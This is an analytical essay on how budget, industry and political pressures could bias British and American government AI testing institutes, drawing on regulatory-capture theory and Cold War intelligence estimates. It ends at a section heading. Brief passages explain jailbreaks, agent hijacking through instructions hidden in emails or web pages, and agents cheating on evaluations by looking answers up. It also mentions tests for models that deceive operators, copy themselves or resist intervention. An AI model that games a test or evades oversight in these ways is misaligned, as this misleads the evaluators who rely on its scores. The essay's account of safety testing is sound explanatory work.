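# Political and Budget Pressures on Government AI Safety Institutes

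## What government AI testing institutes do and where bias can enter

Government AI safety institutes are small technical bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and report their findings. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Britain opened the first institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own after an executive order that year. Both have since changed their names, the American one twice.

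A government AI testing institute needs a budget, a mandate, the favour of whoever governs and the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. Any of these needs could bias what it publishes. It could lean toward alarm, systematically making risk look greater than the evidence supports, or toward reassurance, systematically making risk look smaller, including by silence. A single bad estimate does not count as bias. Bias enters findings through the choices people make when they plan, run and write up a test.

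### The British institute

The British institute (UK AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three companies the institute would later test: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security.

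Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Parliament from Donelan (2023), then technology secretary. It opened on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* explained that the institute made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent.

In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and four things to test:

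- abilities that help people do harm, such as cybercrime, biological or chemical work and disinformation;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of the protections built into AI systems;
- loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

The list has since shrunk. When ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

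### The American centre

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2024) traced it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and described its task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a convenient label for the body under both names.

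Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change accompanied Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Other agencies are also changing their vocabulary. For example, NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) now carries a notice that the agency is updating its communications under the order.

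CAISI's duties differ from those of the British institute. According to its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It assesses both American systems and those of "adversaries", and checks the latter for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a testing laboratory. The page does not name loss of control, one of the four original British topics.

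### What neither body can do

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model or require the company to provide access to it. In the UK institute's founding paper, the government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its channels for sharing information with companies were to be voluntary. In the United States, companies bring their models to CAISI before release "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST.

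Written agreements govern much of this access. Under deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that these deals did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company, and that only proposed legislation would make testing mandatory. CAISI later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

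The American system is arguably less voluntary than it looks. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a channel through which developers could bring models to the government before release. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, stressed that the scheme is expressly voluntary and not a licensing regime. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result "de facto" licensing. Outsiders can't easily settle the point because the administration finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even if Conner is right, the pressure comes from the administration as a whole, and no published rule gives CAISI its own veto.

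An institute can do little when it loses access to models, as events in September 2026 showed. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month, a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle (2026), *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, said the White House had made this request because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The administration had dropped the request by 12 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Throughout, UK AISI had no legal means of obtaining a model from either company.

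| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain opens the AI Safety Institute |
| After the 2023 executive order | The US AI Safety Institute begins work inside NIST |
| August 2024 | The US institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| February 2025 | The British body becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US body becomes CAISI |
| May 2026 | CAISI adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
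| July 2026 | UK AISI moves to the Cabinet Office |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks. The steps in this example are typical.

**Choosing the model and the risk.** Somebody decides that this model deserves the staff's time, and that hacking matters more this month than, say, persuasion. An institute that tests only the skills in which models are improving fastest will produce a run of worrying reports, each of them accurate, and the overall picture will lean toward alarm. Dropping a topic has the opposite effect. If nobody tests for biased decisions, no report will mention any, and readers may take the gap for good news. (Dropping a topic can also be a sensible use of a small staff. The lean lies in letting the silence pass for a finding.)

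**Obtaining access.** Testers can download and test an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. They need the developer's consent to test a closed model before its public release, which is called a pre-deployment test. What they can learn also depends on the terms of access. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a filter on its answers. Testers can check how well the safeguards hold if they get the model with them on, but they need a version without them to find out what the model could do if they failed.

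**Running the tests.** Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They attack models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. If the model works as an agent, taking actions through software tools, they also try agent hijacking, which means hiding instructions in data, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from its task.

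Scores from such tests can be too low or too high. The UK government warned early on of an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. A model that fails a hacking task with poor tools and one attempt may pass it with better tools and fifty attempts, so a low score shows only the minimum the model can do. An agent can also score too high by cheating, for example by finding an answer online that it was meant to work out itself. This worry is common enough that NIST features a CAISI research post on it.

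**Comparing with other models.** A score of 30 tasks out of 100 means little without a comparison. It looks like a large advance if last year's model completed 5, but routine if a rival already on sale completes 32. An institute leaning toward alarm would report only the first comparison, and one leaning toward reassurance only the second, even though a model is no safer because a rival is equally dangerous. Uneven effort also distorts comparisons and is harder to spot. If testers spend a week trying to jailbreak one model and an afternoon on the other, the difference in results will partly reflect the time spent.

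Bias can enter when an institute decides what score is cause for concern. A model that completes 30 of 100 tasks crosses a threshold of 25 but not one of 40. Even with the lower threshold, the result is uncertain. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, a score of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of about 21% to 39%, so testers can't be confident that the true rate is above 25%. Testers who set the threshold after seeing the results can lower it until the model fails, which leans toward alarm, or raise it until the model passes. Setting it beforehand limits this freedom. Demanding proof of actual harm also raises the threshold. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable" risks is a reasonable guard against speculation, but a strict reading of the word would leave little room for dangers that testers can only infer from early signs.

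Bias can enter when an institute writes its conclusion, because the same numbers can support different summaries. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A writer inclined to reassure could report only that open models remain months behind, while one inclined to alarm could report only that the gap is shrinking. The institute's summary avoids this problem by giving both facts.

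Wording can also change after a subject leaves the laboratory. In *AI cyber threats*, an April 2026 letter to business leaders, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that new AI models "are becoming capable of" work that once took rare expertise. That may well be true, but the phrase leaves out how often the models succeed and how well defended their targets are. A busy executive will probably assume something worse than test results would support.

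**Deciding who may read the results.** The results may go to ministers, the developer, other governments or everyone. According to the trade association techUK (2024), UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. These are good reasons to withhold some material, such as instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. But outsiders cannot tell whether an institute left something out for these reasons or because it was convenient. An institute could publish one test in which a model did something frightening and withhold five in which it struggled. It could also send the frightening result privately to the company and publish nothing, leaving the public to assume that all was well. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026) carried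 a report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Readers can check some of these choices much more easily than others. A published report usually includes its comparisons and wording, and often its threshold, so readers can dispute them. It does not show which topics the institute did not choose or which results it did not release. Evidence of those omissions has to come from other sources, such as the institute's mandate, a former employee, a developer's own account of the same test, or a sudden drop in publications.

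### Leaning both ways at once

An institute can exaggerate risks on one subject while playing them down on another. Suppose CAISI tries the same jailbreak on a Chinese model and an American one, and each complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests. The report on the Chinese model leads with the 40 failures and calls them a security risk. The report on the American model says that its safeguards stopped most attempts and that the developer is working on the rest. Every sentence in both reports is accurate, but a reader would conclude that the American model is safer, even though the testers measured no difference. Someone who averaged the two reports would miss the bias because the exaggeration in one would offset the understatement in the other.

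CAISI's tasks make this pattern worth checking for. The centre looks for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, serves as American industry's contact in government and defends American technology against foreign rules. These tasks create incentives, but they don't prove that any finding is biased, and Chinese models might really have weaker safeguards. The British institute could instead treat subjects unevenly, emphasising hacking, which fits its security mandate, while saying nothing about bias, which ministers told it to leave alone. Detecting either pattern requires comparing two models or two risks with similar results on the same test and checking whether the institute described them in the same terms.

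## Three theories of why public agencies lean: capture, budgets and political control

Economists and political scientists developed three theories of agency bias long before governments began testing AI models. Capture theory attributes the bias to the companies an agency deals with, budget maximization theory to officials' desire for larger budgets, and political control theory to the elected politicians who oversee them. The theorists mostly had railways, airlines, armies and consumer regulators in mind, so the theories need some adjustment to apply to an institute that can only test and report.

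### Capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The classic text is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people and companies cannot, so companies look to it for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Established firms usually prefer barriers to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would take a share. Stigler's example of a barrier was the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to allow any new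 trunk airline since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that every American state set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where more of the roads had a good surface. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the trains. The case is striking, but the result on road surfaces suggests that the public's interest in its highways also mattered. A ProMarket reassessment fifty years after Stigler's article put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

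Later writers described kinds of capture that involve no bargain. Companies know much more than officials do about their own processes and costs, so even a conscientious official has to rely on what the companies disclose. Officials who spend years among an industry's managers may also start to think as the managers do, often without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models capture as a change in an official's preferences and shows that it can have a benefit, because a company hoping to win the official over has a reason to produce more information.

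Cultural capture could push an AI institute toward reassurance or alarm, depending on whether its testers absorb developers' confidence in their safeguards or some developers' belief that their own models will soon be very dangerous.

All this makes capture easy to allege. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called the idea "much-abused", and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to discipline it. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

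- say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that companies deliberately worked for this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive doesn't meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss write that if neighbours heard a father and son quarrel days before the father was murdered, the quarrel would justify investigating the son but not convicting him. Showing that an industry benefited from a policy isn't enough either, because it may have benefited by luck or because the policy was good.

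Carpenter and Moss are equally strict about the most quoted document in the field, a letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission overseeing the railways satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter and doesn't show what the commissioners did.

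Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. The truckers and airlines Stigler described wanted more rules, but companies can also get existing rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

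Carpenter and Moss's standard guards against lazy accusations of capture, but it excludes cases where testers drift toward a developer's view without anyone at the company trying to bring that about. The findings would still lean toward the developer. The standard also relies on the public interest, which is hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statutes legislators have passed. But ministers and presidents wrote the AI institutes' founding mandates and have since rewritten them, so that benchmark changes whenever the government's aims do. The original British aim of minimising surprise is a usable substitute. Testers fail by that measure if they knew of a danger and the public first learned of it from an accident, whatever the current mandate says.

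### What companies could capture in a body that cannot regulate

An institute that can't license, fine or forbid can't directly grant any of Stigler's four favours. But it does have some control over what people believe about a company's products, and companies could try in several ways to influence how it uses that control.

Developers could influence the scope of the tests. A developer gains if testers concentrate on risks that its own model handles well, or on problems in rival products. Just as Stigler's butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, a company that sells access to a closed model would profit from a frightening report on free open-weight models. This kind of capture would produce alarming but accurately worded reports about other companies' models. Testing could also become a barrier to entry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes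 the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large firms bear the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones. If customers came to expect a government test, companies with whole departments for dealing with testers would have an advantage.

Thresholds matter to developers because a company can tolerate a long list of tests if the score that triggers concern is set just above what its model achieves.

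Olney saw the railway commission as a source of endorsement. Similarly, an AI developer can tell customers and legislators that government scientists examined its model, even if those scientists published nothing or found serious faults. Legislators may then feel less need for a binding law. This can happen even if the institute's staff write nothing misleading, so it is hard for them to prevent.

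Leaving out a finding is probably the easiest favour an institute can do for a developer, and Carpenter and Moss's third requirement is hardest to meet in such cases. Suppose a developer reads a draft report and objects to a section on persuasion, and the institute publishes the report without that section. The developer may have spotted a real error, as companies reviewing technical drafts often do. To call the omission capture, an investigator would need the draft, the objection and some evidence that the section was sound. Evidence that the institute depends on developers for models and staff would by itself establish only a motive.

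### Budget maximization

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), William Niskanen, then an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, looked for the source of bias inside the agency. He assumed that officials try to maximize their bureau's total budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even a public-spirited official needs money to get things done. He also said that a bureau offers its sponsor, the legislature or ministry that pays, a whole programme for a total budget instead of selling its work piece by piece, so the sponsor must accept or reject the entire offer.

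For example, suppose an institute carries out *Q* evaluations in a year. The sponsor values them at *B = aQ − bQ²*, so each extra evaluation is worth less than the last. They cost *C = cQ + dQ²*, so each extra one costs more. (Niskanen writes *b*/2 instead of *b*, but the difference is only notation.) In this example, *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 40 and *d* = 1, in any unit of money.

The number of evaluations is efficient when the next one would cost as much as it is worth. After Q evaluations, the next is worth about 100 − 2Q and costs about 40 + 2Q, which are equal at Q = 15. Those 15 evaluations are worth 1,275 in total and cost 825, leaving the sponsor 450 better off.

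Budget-maximizing officials instead ask for the largest budget the sponsor would accept, up to the full value *B*, provided it covers their costs. The budget would peak at 50 evaluations, but costs equal it at a lower number, where *aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ²*. This gives *Q = (a − c)/(b + d)*, or 30, with a budget of 2,100. The sponsor accepts because the programme is worth exactly what it costs. The last 15 evaluations cost 1,275 but were worth only 825, and this loss of 450 cancels the sponsor's gain on the first 15.

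Suppose the institute issues a warning that makes the sponsor value evaluations more, raising *a* to 120. The bureau's output becomes 80/2 = 40 and its budget becomes 3,200. A 20% rise in *a* has raised the budget by 52%.

| Case | Evaluations | Value to sponsor | Cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient output, *a* = 100 | 15 | 1,275 | 825 | +450 |
| Budget-maximizing bureau, *a* = 100 | 30 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
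| The same bureau after a justified warning, *a* = 120 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| The same bureau after a false warning, true *a* = 100 | 40 | 2,400 | 3,200 | −800 |

The step with the warning is a fairly natural extension of Niskanen's model. He expected bureaus to promote their work, for instance by citing a public "need" or a military "requirement", but he didn't discuss warnings about technological risk. The officials receive 3,200 whether or not the warning was justified, so a budget that grows after an alarming report is no evidence that the report exaggerated.

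The term *a* measures how much the sponsor values the institute's work, which isn't the same as how dangerous AI is. A frightened minister may pay more for testing, but one who is courting investors may pay more for a body that calms the public. In that case, officials seeking a larger budget would lean toward reassurance. The usual claim that testers exaggerate danger to get money depends on the assumption that fear increases funding.

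Niskanen developed the theory in his 1971 book and concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsor. Critics objected that the theory assumes a passive sponsor. Real legislatures and finance ministries can audit, bargain and refuse, and one that knew the institute's costs could offer 825 for 15 evaluations. An audit for waste wouldn't be enough, though, because the bureau in the example carries out its 30 evaluations as cheaply as possible. The auditor would have to ask whether the sixteenth evaluation was worth doing, and in a field this technical, the institute employs the people best able to answer.

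Niskanen revised the theory in a 1975 article, which Wikisum's *Niskanen* summarizes, replacing the total budget with the discretionary budget, roughly what remains after a bureau has covered its minimum costs. In the example, officials who want the most money left over would carry out 15 evaluations, the efficient number, and keep the spare 450 for better offices or favourite projects. After the warning they would carry out 20 and keep 800. Under the revised theory, then, officials no longer carry out too many evaluations, but they still gain from a warning.

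Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want big budgets. In his bureau-shaping model, they prefer interesting work in small, elite bodies close to political power, and they try to hand routine tasks to others. This model seems to fit an AI institute better than Niskanen's does. Researchers with these preferences would rather study a new form of deception than repeat an old test on a new model. Their reports might then unintentionally lean toward alarm, because new failures make better research than old tests that models keep passing. After interviewing senior British civil servants, some researchers concluded that Dunleavy had misdescribed what officials want and paid too little attention to the politics around them.

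Scholars have tested budget maximization at length, notably in Blais and Dion's *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (1991), with mixed results. In many countries, departments have shrunk where the theory implies they should grow. A defender can fairly reply that officials wanted more money but failed to get it, since an official may exaggerate even in a bid that fails. The institutes' budget requests would therefore be better evidence than their actual budgets, which can settle only part of the question.

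### Political control

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor funds the agency and otherwise does little. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), argued that American politicians had much more control over agencies than that. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer and competition regulator. In the 1970s the FTC pursued companies that advertised to children, oil companies, cereal makers and undertakers. By 1979 it had a reputation as a runaway agency, and Congress held hostile hearings and curbed its powers.

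Weingast and Moran thought that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted until the overseers changed. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee that supervised it had served there before. They measured senators' views using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' individual votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC came into conflict with the new subcommittee because it still had many cases in progress and a chairman aligned with the previous members.

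*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) formally tests whether agencies act independently or under the control of Congress. Its statistical evidence covers the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the congressional subcommittee overseeing the commission was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses.

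The evidence is suggestive, but the correlation could have another cause. A consumer movement popular enough to get its allies onto the subcommittee may also have influenced the commission's staff directly. The estimates also stop in 1976, just before the turnover that would have tested them best.

The point about hearings has lasted better. People who believed the FTC was out of control noted how rarely Congress investigated it. Weingast and Moran replied that officials who fear punishment will behave, leaving Congress nothing to investigate. Rare hearings are therefore consistent with either an independent agency or an obedient one. Similarly, if no minister has ever been caught changing an AI institute's reports, the staff may already be writing reports that ministers find acceptable.

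Politicians have to control work that they don't understand and have no time to watch. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) distinguishes oversight, which means monitoring, rewarding and punishing officials, from procedures that shape decisions beforehand. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why politicians need the procedures. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a compromise, and an agency then moves policy closer to what the president wanted. The two chambers would like to restore the compromise, but the president prefers the new policy and can veto the correction. It is therefore safer to constrain the agency before it acts.

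One such constraint is what they call a fire alarm. Politicians make it easy for affected groups to see what an agency is doing and complain, and then need only respond to the complaints. If an AI institute's report exaggerates the dangers of a model, the developer will notice at once and know which officials to contact. People exposed to a danger that the report plays down can't complain, because they don't know about it. A government that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about reports that overstate danger.

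The theory also needs adjusting because the institutes' overseers face fewer obstacles than the American politicians in these models. The executive can redirect both bodies without passing a law, so a veto is hardly a risk. McCubbins and colleagues already thought that presidents had an advantage over Congress, since they appoint agency heads and can remove many of them. One would look for this advantage in the institutes' dismissals and reporting lines.

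Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, argued that procedures which secure political control produce little new technical information, while those which promote technical competence often let an agency drift from what politicians want. A government that insisted on approving every sentence of an evaluation would learn less from it. Procedures also don't always work as intended. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested whether the consultation process for a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, favoured the reform's intended beneficiaries. It found that officials responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money.

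Politicians can also change an agency's findings without giving any instructions about them, because people leave. In the mathematical model in *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020), strong presidential direction discourages officials who care about policy. Moderates resign to avoid being party to decisions they dislike, while those with more extreme views may wait for the next president. If control keeps alternating between opposed presidents, extremists and poor performers make up a growing share of the staff. The model leaves out many other influences, such as the chance for some researchers to double their salary at an AI company, but it suggests comparing who wrote the reports before and after an election, as well as what the reports found.

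### Scientific reputation

Carpenter has also developed a theory in which officials protect their agency's reputation. His main case is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Its power rests partly on the belief of doctors, companies and politicians that its scientists are competent and careful, and the scientists act to maintain that belief. To outsiders, this can look like capture. A cautious regulator may treat large, familiar firms better than newcomers because it knows more about them, without any improper influence. Carpenter and Moss cite a similar model of Carpenter's as a reason not to infer capture from who benefits.

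Reputation should matter even more to a body with no legal powers, because its findings have an effect only if people believe them. But concern for reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. A missed danger becomes public when somebody gets hurt, while a false alarm may never come to light, because the testers can say that their warning led people to take precautions. Concern for reputation would therefore favour alarm about severe risks that outsiders can't check. It should make staff careful when they test open-weight models, because other researchers can repeat the test and embarrass an institute that exaggerated.

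### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Topics | Wording | Publication | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by developers | Risks that cooperating companies handle well; faults in their rivals' models | Mild about cooperating companies, harsher about rivals | Staff delay or drop results that those companies dislike | Little change while the same companies supply the models |
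| Budget maximization | Risks that worry whoever pays, especially those that need costly tests | Most urgent before spending decisions, if fear brings money | Striking results appear quickly or go straight to the sponsor | Staff present much the same work in the new government's terms |
| Political control | Whatever ministers or the president care about | In line with government policy, including its view of foreign rivals | Staff hold back results that would embarrass the government | Topics and wording change, after a lag for work in progress; some staff leave |
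| Scientific reputation | Risks that the staff can measure well | Careful where outsiders can check, less so elsewhere | Staff publish methods and corrections but hold back weak work | Findings change little; staff resist pressure or resign |

A lot of what an institute does fits several of these rows. A run of reports on hacking could mean that officials want security funding, that ministers ordered the work, or that models have become much better at hacking.

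Cases where the pressures conflict are the most useful for comparing the theories. For example, if a developer gives an institute generous access while quarrelling publicly with the government, capture theory predicts gentle reports on its models and political control theory predicts harsh ones. If the reports are gentle toward that company but equally gentle toward developers who refuse access, there is little support for either theory.

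Timing can help test the budget theory. An institute that secures its budget for several years has less to gain, for a while, from alarming or reassuring its sponsor, even though the companies and the government are the same as before. If its warnings cluster before spending decisions and ease off afterwards, capture would be a poor explanation. A change of government can test the political control theory if the companies and the budget stay the same. A change in the institute's emphasis would then suggest political control, but only if the new government wants something different from what the developers want. When a government favours the industry, capture and political control both predict a shift toward reassurance, and readers can't tell from the published reports alone which one caused it.

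Private documents could help distinguish between the three theories. Budget bids show what officials told their funders, and a bid that was more alarming than the public report on the same tests would be evidence for Niskanen's budget theory. Successive drafts of a report show who asked for a change, when, and on what grounds. If a company and a minister both objected to a paragraph before it was removed, the order of the drafts may be the only way to tell whose objection led to the removal.

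## How security and intelligence agencies have overstated and understated threats

AI institutes' budget bids and successive drafts are hard to obtain. Intelligence agencies have left a better record because governments have declassified many of their old estimates, which anyone can now compare with what turned out to be true. Like the institutes, the agencies judged dangers that outsiders couldn't see, for governments that often preferred a particular answer.

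### What threat inflation means

Threat inflation is the presentation of a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall (2009) defined it more narrowly, as an attempt by elites to create such concern. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, adopted their definition. It requires somebody to be trying, which is hard to prove. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, instead listed four signs that a reader can look for in the claims themselves:

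- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case claims on a whole series of questions that have little to do with each other;
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence;
- circular reasoning, such as using a ruler's hostile intentions as proof that he has weapons, and the weapons as proof of his intentions.

The second sign is useful because honest mistakes should go in both directions. If analysts get six unrelated questions wrong, and each error is as likely to be reassuring as alarming, all six errors will be alarming only about 1.6% of the time. This doesn't hold if the questions are related, because one mistaken assumption can then produce six alarming errors without any bad faith.

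The same signs in reverse would show a bias toward reassurance. Disinterested experts are hard to find in either case, because the people with access to secret evidence usually work for someone with a stake in it.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American intelligence at first badly underestimated Soviet nuclear progress. In 1945 most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and it tested one on 29 August 1949. Three weeks after the test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

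Six years later the error was an overestimate. At a 1955 air display near Moscow, the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten Bison, a new long-range jet bomber, past the reviewing stand in different formations. Those ten were probably all the Bison that existed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft under repair, inferred a fleet of up to 40.

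In 1954, American analysts expected the Soviets to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956, they predicted 400 Bison jets by that date, along with 300 of the propeller-driven Bear. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bison in all and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the jet forecast was much more accurate before the air display than after it. The analysts gave the 1956 totals even though they admitted that they lacked the information to predict the future fleet with confidence.

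The alleged gap helped the US Air Force and others who wanted more American bombers. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes how the push for higher production intensified after the display. Evidence against the gap came in July 1956, when U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them. By 1958 the CIA and its partners had cut their projections to roughly realistic levels. But the flights were secret, so President Eisenhower couldn't show the photographs to the people who accused him of falling behind.

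By then the debate had shifted to missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of the missiles had begun. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints the forecast that American agencies agreed on in February 1960, along with the Air Force's dissent and the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

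| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet missile deployment for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts saw the Soviets keep testing their first missile, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. The SS-6 worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon, because it needed huge launch facilities and fuel that couldn't stay in its tanks for long. The Soviets built only a handful of launchers and waited for the next models.

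There were reasons for doubt at the time. One CIA official calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of the workers. Analysts explained this away by noting, correctly, that the U-2 had photographed only part of the country.

The agencies' estimates also matched their interests. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force stood to gain bombers and missiles from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Bird and Bird conclude that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit. The Army and Navy's estimate was the most accurate, but it also suited their interests and was still more than twice the real figure. Senators who opposed Eisenhower, including John Kennedy, used leaked estimates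 against him. Khrushchev also benefited, because the Americans believed his bluff.

Secrecy within the government made the problem worse. The Air Force kept a long list of suspected launch sites to itself until an interagency committee demanded it. The committee's experts reviewed about 95 possible sites and could confirm only one, the known test range.

Satellites settled the dispute over the missile gap. The first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. That September, four years after the controversy began, the agencies sharply reduced their estimate of Soviet missiles. The correction took so long partly because they had to show that missiles were absent, which meant looking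 almost everywhere.

### Underestimates in the 1960s and Team B

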